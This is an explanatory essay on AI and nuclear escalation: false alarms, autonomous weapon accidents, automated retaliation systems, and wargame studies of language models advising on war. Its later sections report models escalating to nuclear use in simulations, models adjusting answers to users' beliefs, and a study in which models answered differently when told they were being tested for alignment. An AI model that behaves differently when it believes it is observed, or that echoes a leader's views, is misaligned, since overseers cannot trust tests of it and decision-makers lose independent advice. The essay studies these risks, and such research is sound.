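Radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, minutes after a satellite can detect the launch. Leaders who have to act before then must rely on the estimates in the middle column. In a crisis, waiting a few more minutes for radar could therefore cut the estimated chance of attack from 91 to 9 per cent.

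On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. His decision was harder than it looks now, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. An officer who had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent before the alarm should have believed it if he considered nothing else.

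Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while a false alarm could easily show five, the chance of attack falls from 91 to 9 per cent, the same as when the radar detects nothing.

If the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to its missiles, it would have launched them in response to a false alarm. A system that just passed the alarm to the leadership would have been less dangerous, but the leaders would have had only a few minutes to think of Petrov's objection themselves. Better software could have taken the number of missiles into account if its designers had thought of it. They would have had to train it on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones, and the simulations would have reflected how they expected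 an attack to look.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its users fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive, so its estimates reflected what they already expected. VRYAN contributed to another scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. In terms of the calculation, it inflated the prior probability of an attack, and when that prior is high enough, almost any alarm looks like an attack.

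Human officers also train on simulated attacks, as Horowitz points out in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. He thinks the useful question is how well people did the job before. Petrov's case can't show that. It became famous because he was right, and nobody knows how many other officers would have reported an attack or what Soviet leaders would have done about it.

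Players in a simulated nuclear crisis trusted AI advice when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it didn't. If people treat such advice the same way in a real crisis, an AI adviser might not have changed Petrov's mind. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes the workshop, where groups played the same crisis first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added software that flagged points where bias might enter.

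This makes some sense, since an alarm should count for less when an attack is unlikely. But a player who ignores every unwelcome result is no longer weighing evidence, and an officer who already expects war would accept a false alarm just as readily. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so the exercise can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of practice.

### Accidents that look like attacks

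A 2023 publication from the US National Defense University Press distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental if it follows from something nobody intended, such as an autonomous patrol boat firing on a fishing vessel that its software mistook for a warship. It is inadvertent if somebody acted on purpose without realising how the other side would see it, for example by sending the patrol boat into waters that the rival regards as vital.

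The rival sees only a burning vessel and has to guess whether a person ordered the attack. Jervis's work on misperception suggests that it will tend to assume that someone did, because leaders see their rivals as more centralised than those rivals are. The same problem has arisen without autonomous systems. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, and the United States came close to bombing air-defence sites on the island.

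Autonomous weapons make a mistaken attack harder to explain. Outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a weapon has, and at first its owners may not know why it fired. A deliberate attacker would also blame the software, so that excuse should hardly change a rival's estimate of whether the attack was intended. The owners could make it more believable by doing something a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as withdrawing their other boats or handing over the weapon's records. Everyone who saw the US Navy's drone vessel capsize a tugboat knew it was a test. If the vessel had rammed a Chinese coastguard ship, Beijing would have had little besides Washington's word as evidence that it was an accident.

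The research organisation RAND explored this danger in a wargame, in which people played the decision-makers in an imaginary future conflict over East Asia, with autonomous systems in common use (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020). The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which works only if the other side notices the change and interprets it correctly.

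According to RAND's findings, which DefenceTalk reposted, deterrence has largely involved people trying to understand other people, and machines add further "pathways". If a captain slows down to show that he is backing off, a human lookout may understand, but targeting software might register only an easier target. RAND recommended playing further scenarios, and its game is best read as an example of how such a crisis could go.

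*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a more tightly scripted game about AI-enabled weapons, in which an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Over two moves, experts played officials advising the US president, and the designers made sure that no option, including doing nothing, was clearly best. Most of the experts leaned towards an American point of view. A game like this can show how American officials might use such weapons, but it is a poor guide to how Beijing would interpret an accident.

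A government that suspects an attack was deliberate may still choose not to retaliate. Chinese officials rejected the American explanation for the Belgrade embassy bombing, but China did not respond with force. An accident is most dangerous when the rival believes it was deliberate and expects another attack if it waits.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) warns that armed drones may make leaders quicker to use force by making it seem less risky. This warning is about the decision to send a drone, and the effect may be different after the other side shoots it down.

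In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, after Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it. The United States responded with a cyber attack instead of an airstrike.

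These incidents differed in other ways too, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared responses to the loss of a drone and of a crewed plane in otherwise identical scenarios. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three learned that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

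All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One of these teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator", and some players joked about the loss. An officer on a team that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off", which fits the finding that angry people accept more risk. But the players spent most of their time on practical matters, such as preventing another attack and protecting America's reputation.

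If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. So the difference is probably real, at least for players like these. But the games can't show how often a real headquarters would hold back. Even if half of all such teams would order strikes over a drone, four teams in a row would decline about once in 16 tries. Lin-Greenberg himself says that wargames are not predictive, but these seven do well at showing that a response is plausible and recording the reasons people give for it.

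He checked the result with a survey of 158 American officers, who chose a response on a five-point scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. The survey is firmer evidence of the difference, but the officers answered alone and nobody had to act on their answers.

Restraint also gives the rival a reason to think that shooting down drones is safe. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players may be more willing to do so. Suppose that crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 60 per cent chance of a retaliatory strike. If drones lead to four shootdowns a year, each with a 20 per cent chance, the expected number of strikes rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even though each shootdown is less likely to provoke one.

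A rival may also misjudge which machines matter. A state that loses drone after drone may eventually retaliate, and it may treat the loss of even one drone that watches for nuclear missiles as serious. The aircraft in the games were unarmed and remotely piloted. An autonomous drone that shoots back could kill members of the rival's crew, which would give the rival a reason to retaliate.

### Threats that leaders cannot take back

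In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, and makes sure the other driver sees it, will probably win. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear threats. An angry leader might carry out a suicidal threat, but an adversary would have much less reason to doubt that an automatic system would.

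The Soviet Union built something close to this, a Cold War system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. By most accounts, once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If most accounts are right, people still made the final decision, and a false satellite alarm like Petrov's would not have triggered the system, because nothing had exploded. A leader who trusted Perimeter could also wait during an alarm instead of launching immediately. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an attack.

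Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an openly announced automatic system would make a threat more effective. Their British participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read a second version in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that AI would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

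In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague threat and 56 per cent after an explicit one. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin would decide. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 11 per cent for the other explicit threat. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would have the final say. People still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

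The third experiment tested 117 members of the UK Parliament, who read both explicit versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both, yet were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. Automation therefore seems to make a threat somewhat more effective, but its effect on the people closest to real decisions was smaller than the headline idea implies.

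The experiment also made the threat more credible than a real one would be by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would wonder whether Putin was bluffing or could secretly switch it off, because nobody outside Russia could see a setting in the system's software.

If the threat is real, errors become much more dangerous. Suppose a sensor with the false-alarm rate used above, 0.1 per cent a day, triggered the launch automatically. The chance of an accidental launch would be 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 per cent, over a 30-day crisis and about 31 per cent over a year. Members of the public thought an accident more likely with the automatic system, by about 13 points in the first experiment, but the MPs' answers showed no significant difference.

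An enemy could also attack the system itself. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. The hacking may not have caused the launches, and governments may not act as players in a game do. Still, the games suggest that an automatic system would be a tempting target when an attack on it would be most dangerous.

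Some American strategists have nevertheless called for a US version of Dead Hand. They argue that faster weapons leave too little time for a president to respond, so only an automatic system can guarantee retaliation.

### Does a secure arsenal make a state careful?

Horowitz thinks that how dangerously a state automates depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are sure that some of their missiles will survive gain little by reacting at machine speed, so they can wait for radar confirmation. Leaders who fear losing all their missiles in a first strike have much more reason to launch on warning or hand decisions to software. Horowitz therefore worries more about North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, than about the United States.

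Russia fits the argument in some ways. It inherited Perimeter and has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle meant to carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz connects such projects with Russia's conventional weakness. China fits less well. According to Horowitz, its leaders have feared for decades that the United States would strike them directly, yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is weak evidence in either direction, because it was easy to make and nobody can check whether it is being kept.

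AI could also change the confidence on which the argument rests. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might help an attacker find missile trucks and submarines that could once hide safely. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. If an attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres from where it was found. The attacker would have to find and hit nearly all the trucks at once, and finding submarines is harder still. But a government could become reckless merely because it believes it might lose its missiles, and the leaders most prone to worst-case thinking will believe this first.

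The strongest opposing view is that accidents depend less on a state's motives than on the systems it builds. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failures are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons. A state that trusts its submarines may still use AI in the ordinary radars and satellites that also warn of nuclear attack. Even if each program works well on its own, their combined errors may produce an alarm that nobody anticipated. Horowitz accepts that this would be a reason for him to worry more, but objects that people can't measure a risk they can't specify. His objection is a fair criticism of the research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

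The experiments on nuclear threats raise another problem for Horowitz's argument. A state might automate to intimidate a neighbour, even if its own missiles are safe. In the Estonian scenario, Russia was attacking, not trying to survive. Horowitz's best answer is that leaders like to keep control and the option of backing down, which an automatic system takes away. Autocrats may feel differently if they trust a machine more than their own officers.

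Horowitz also expects the danger to change with experience. People often trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. He lacks the data to test this pattern on nuclear systems. He also notes that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning. Petrov's distrust of a new system was useful in this way.

### What states could agree on

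The most popular proposal is to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. Britain, France and the United States made this commitment in 2022, before the agreement between Biden and Xi. Horowitz suggests that other states could join but doubts that anyone could verify a treaty, since no government will let rivals inspect its nuclear software.

The promise also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a leader who approves a launch four minutes after a false alarm has kept it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching weapons by itself distracts from more realistic threats. Based on the warning calculation, a more useful rule would be that no state should launch until a second, independent kind of sensor has confirmed the attack. States with few missiles would be least willing to accept this rule, because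 they fear losing their missiles while they wait.

Hotlines can help keep accidents from escalating. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to settle. If two autonomous ships exchange fire within seconds, a call will come too late to prevent it, but it can still keep governments from sending more ships. A call works better if officials have already agreed what they will say and what evidence they will share.

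Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. States would discuss accidents and notify one another about the autonomous systems they deploy. He thinks the original reduced the risk of conflict only mildly, and that the new version would work best in peacetime. Governments would also hesitate to share details that might reveal weaknesses or help a rival improve its own systems.

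Limits on where autonomous weapons may operate are easier to verify than promises about software, because a rival can see where a ship or aircraft is. Two states could keep armed autonomous vessels a fixed distance from each other's coasts, or out of a disputed strait. A state can also adopt such a limit alone. In Lin-Greenberg's games, one team that lost a drone moved its later reconnaissance flights further from the border. But navies most want uncrewed patrols in places such as the Taiwan Strait, where an accident would be most dangerous. Each side would also suspect that the other wanted the limit only to weaken its position there.

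## Machine advice on whether to go to war

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A leader can keep that promise and still ask software whether the other side is about to attack, what the options are and how the enemy would respond. The same questions arise before any war, and a government could now put them to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

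### What a language model could do for a leader

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Suppose the two states in the border dispute are still at peace when rockets land on one side of the frontier. The government of the state that was hit could have a model condense thousands of intercepted messages into two pages for the cabinet. Its staff could ask the model for courses of action, the military term for alternative plans, such as a protest, a blockade or an air strike. They could also have it play the neighbour's leader, to see how each plan might go.

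Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how software could do the planning for South Korea's armed forces. It would work out the mission's objectives and limits, generate options, test them in simulated battles and pick the best. All the options depend on an earlier estimate of what the enemy is likely to do, so a mistake in that estimate spoils them all.

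American forces already have some of these tools. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several, including Thunderforge, a project meant to draft operation plans and run automated wargames. Park and colleagues cite a report that Claude helps analyse intelligence and rank possible targets inside the Maven system. These tools serve commanders and their staffs, and it is still only a forecast that leaders will use similar ones when deciding whether to go to war.

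### How its errors could combine with a leader's

Suppose a head of government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a neighbouring country is preparing an invasion, and an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees. The leader should then raise the estimate to 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 86 per cent. But if the adviser always agrees with the leader, the agreement provides no information and the estimate should stay at 60 per cent.

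Language models can behave like the second adviser. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites research in which models adjusted their answers to users' beliefs. A leader who asks "How should we respond to their preparations for war?" has already told the model to assume that the other side is preparing for war. Several ministries that consult the same model may also seem to confirm one another when they are only repeating the same error.

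Erskine and Miller also worry about contradictory advice. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations that often compete, and each could build its own system. A president would then have to choose between machine assessments during a crisis, and would probably be most convinced by the one that fitted his existing view.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information while speeding up the crisis. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, thinks very short deadlines would give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*. Those deadlines would also leave planners less time to check its advice.

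### Models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them, in rare cases, turned to violence or nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had models play the same Taiwan Strait war game as American experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

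In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, such as a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and disclosed the change only to the affected model.

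At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic strike, which would hit the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents stepped back after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level.

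Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost all four matches against the other models. In games with a fixed end it won six of eight, and used nuclear weapons in every one. In one of them it held back for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn. This resembles the human tendency to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. A leader facing defeat might therefore get advice that repeats the leader's own error, and mistake it for an independent view. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the story.

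The 95 per cent figure also needs some care because it seems to include accidents, as Payne's totals for all-out war do, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. The instructions also encouraged boldness. Some of those given to a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude then gave that as its reason for acting. Payne treats such reasoning as support for the theory that rising powers take risks, but much of it came from the prompt.

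### The same question, different answers

Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers, and gave each scenario to eight models five times. Models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation. They chose to threaten it much more often, and threats and use together made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

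Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of decisions. The two sides in each of Payne's games made an average of about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as differences in the models and scenarios, and the way one side's escalation provokes the other's. So a model that looks cautious when asked one question may be much less cautious over a month of crisis.

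The answers were also unstable. All five attempts at an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that a second attempt might produce a different one. Asking repeatedly would reveal the instability but not which answer is right. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

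The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added sentences about the danger did. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states do have different nuclear policies. But the difference matters if a government uses a model to play its enemy. A model that has learned from Western writing about North Korea may repeat what American officials already expect, and they may treat this as new evidence.

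The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a state that could destroy a defenceless rival in the last round of a game. When the state was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In another test, telling the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing on nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, but cannot check this without seeing the training data.

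GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that scenario, though it had been the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent had presented the task as a board game, told the models to win, assured them that the rival could not retaliate, and left out any mention of civilians. The contrast is good evidence that a model's caution in one test does little to predict its advice in another. Wording can also encourage restraint. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models escalated more after prompts that stressed coercion, while prompts that appealed to norms sharply reduced escalation.

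### Which targets a model would accept

Leaders who widen a war also decide what to attack. Drinkall measured how language models make this choice in 90 simulated crises across three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved. The benchmark counts attacks on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses. It also gives a simulated figure for the civilian deaths a model would accept, based on the casualty values that armed forces use.

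All three models attacked civilian objects, breaching the duty of distinction at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty figure rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so military staff who tested a model only on the opening day of a war would underestimate the harm it later proposed. Drinkall tested the models as their developers supplied them, but armed forces would probably adapt them first. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how military versions would behave, though they are a reason to test those versions.

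### When the model knows it is being tested

Tests of a model's advice on war can mislead if the model answers differently when told it is being tested. In September 2026 Chupilkin published an experiment in which 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Each scenario rated the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as low or high. The models answered with a number from 0, definitely no war, to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

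That sentence cut average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12, mostly because success and public support lost influence. After Chupilkin adjusted for the lower scores, the weight on civilian deaths rose too little to distinguish from no change. So the models did not generally become more sensitive to civilian deaths, although a tester who looked only at the ranking of facts would think they had.

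The prompt mentions no attack to defend against, so the war would be illegal under the UN Charter. A legal adviser ought to answer close to 0 however good the odds, and by that standard the models did better when told of the test. But if a defence ministry told a model it was being tested, the model might behave differently in a crisis. Chupilkin concludes only that the models' answers depended on whether the prompt mentioned a test, not that any model was deceiving anyone. The sentence mentioning the test was unusually blunt, and real evaluations may give subtler cues with smaller effects.

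### What a simulated crisis cannot show

Nobody dies in these games, and the models' instructions often make winning the goal, so people playing them might use nuclear weapons freely too. That makes Lamparth's comparison with experts valuable. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their rates cannot show that models are more warlike than officials. The rates also cannot be checked against real decisions, because no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between nuclear powers.

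League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players with a long-standing border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate. The cause could be the training text, the later training that shapes a model's answers, the wording of the scenario or the rules of the game. A government would need to know which, because it can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but cannot easily retrain a model.

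The largest gap in these studies is that the models mostly acted as leaders or recommended moves to nobody in particular. A real leader could reject the advice, ask for its reasons or consult a general. The most important experiment would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, make some of the advice bad, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people working with models, and for expert answers to their scenarios.

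### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war, with features varied at random, and rated how far they trusted it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

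Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Officers trusted technology that shared control with a person (0.68) more than fully autonomous (0.59) or manually operated versions. They preferred uses such as collecting intelligence and protecting troops to strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level than at the lowest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of an arms race will make officers trust AI.

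Lushenko presents his survey of officers as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology that "US Army forces adopt" in a war already under way. None of them rated software that advised a president on whether to start a war. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level, and he may be right, but the survey did not test this.

The result also does not show that officers would resist bad advice. The survey's descriptions told them how precise the system was and how many civilians would die, but officers using real software would not know its errors in advance. The survey is better evidence of what armed forces would have to demonstrate before officers willingly used such systems.

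### Wider evidence or less deliberation

Contributors to Erskine and Miller's edited collection on AI and the decision to go to war disagree about whether AI would improve that decision. Those in favour argue that machine learning can search far more data than any staff and find patterns that people would miss, so a cabinet that relied on three trusted advisers might learn of evidence that none of them had seen. Vold, one of the contributors, adds that software could narrow and rank the possible courses of action, help commanders picture how events might develop, and compensate for tiredness and emotion.

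Software that ranks the options can help an exhausted commander, but it also determines which options the commander considers. If it drops a negotiated withdrawal because similar ones failed before, a minister may never ask about it. Renic argues in the collection that relying on such systems stops leaders from developing the political and moral wisdom to ask the right questions. He thinks they need a "tragic sensibility" for decisions about war. As with other worries about lost practice, the evidence for this is thin, and most leaders decide on war too rarely to get much practice anyway.

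Erskine and Miller think that fluent text makes people more likely to defer to a language model, because they take the text for the product of reasoning. They stress that the model does not aim at truth and only produces probable text. This matters less than they suggest, since a weather model does not aim at truth either and forecasters still have good reason to trust it. But forecasters can check its predictions the next day, whereas a government that attacks because a model predicted an invasion will never learn whether the invasion was coming.

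Erskine and Davis argue that as advisory systems spread through a government, they will change its structure and culture and weaken its ability to learn from mistakes. They think a state that learns less will also respond less to foreign criticism and follow the rules on using force less closely. No wargame could detect these changes, because they would happen slowly over many years.

The other dispute is about responsibility. Governments that go to war have to justify it, and inquiries such as Britain's into the 2003 invasion of Iraq rely on the records officials leave. Logan fears that AI will replace some of those records with outputs nobody can explain. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators could assign responsibility without a full account of how the software worked. Osoba, another contributor, wants minimum standards for how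 governments run decision systems that combine people and AI.

A government could record every question its officials asked a model, every answer they received, the version of the model, and the name of whoever passed the answer on. Officials could also repeat important questions and record any disagreements between the answers, so that an inquiry could tell whether ministers had seen consistent advice or had picked one answer from several. Neither measure would require the model to explain its reasoning. Some officials would have a reason to support such a log because it would protect those who asked careful questions, but leaders who wanted a particular answer would have a reason to oppose it.

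Diplomats have hardly begun to discuss machine advice on whether to go to war. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 61 states endorsed a non-binding plan that lists a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI. Erskine and Miller welcome the plan, but point out that negotiators still concentrate on weapons and that governments keep their deliberations about war secret. Other states would have no way to see what a rival's leader had asked a chatbot, although they could see the rival's autonomous ship in a disputed strait.
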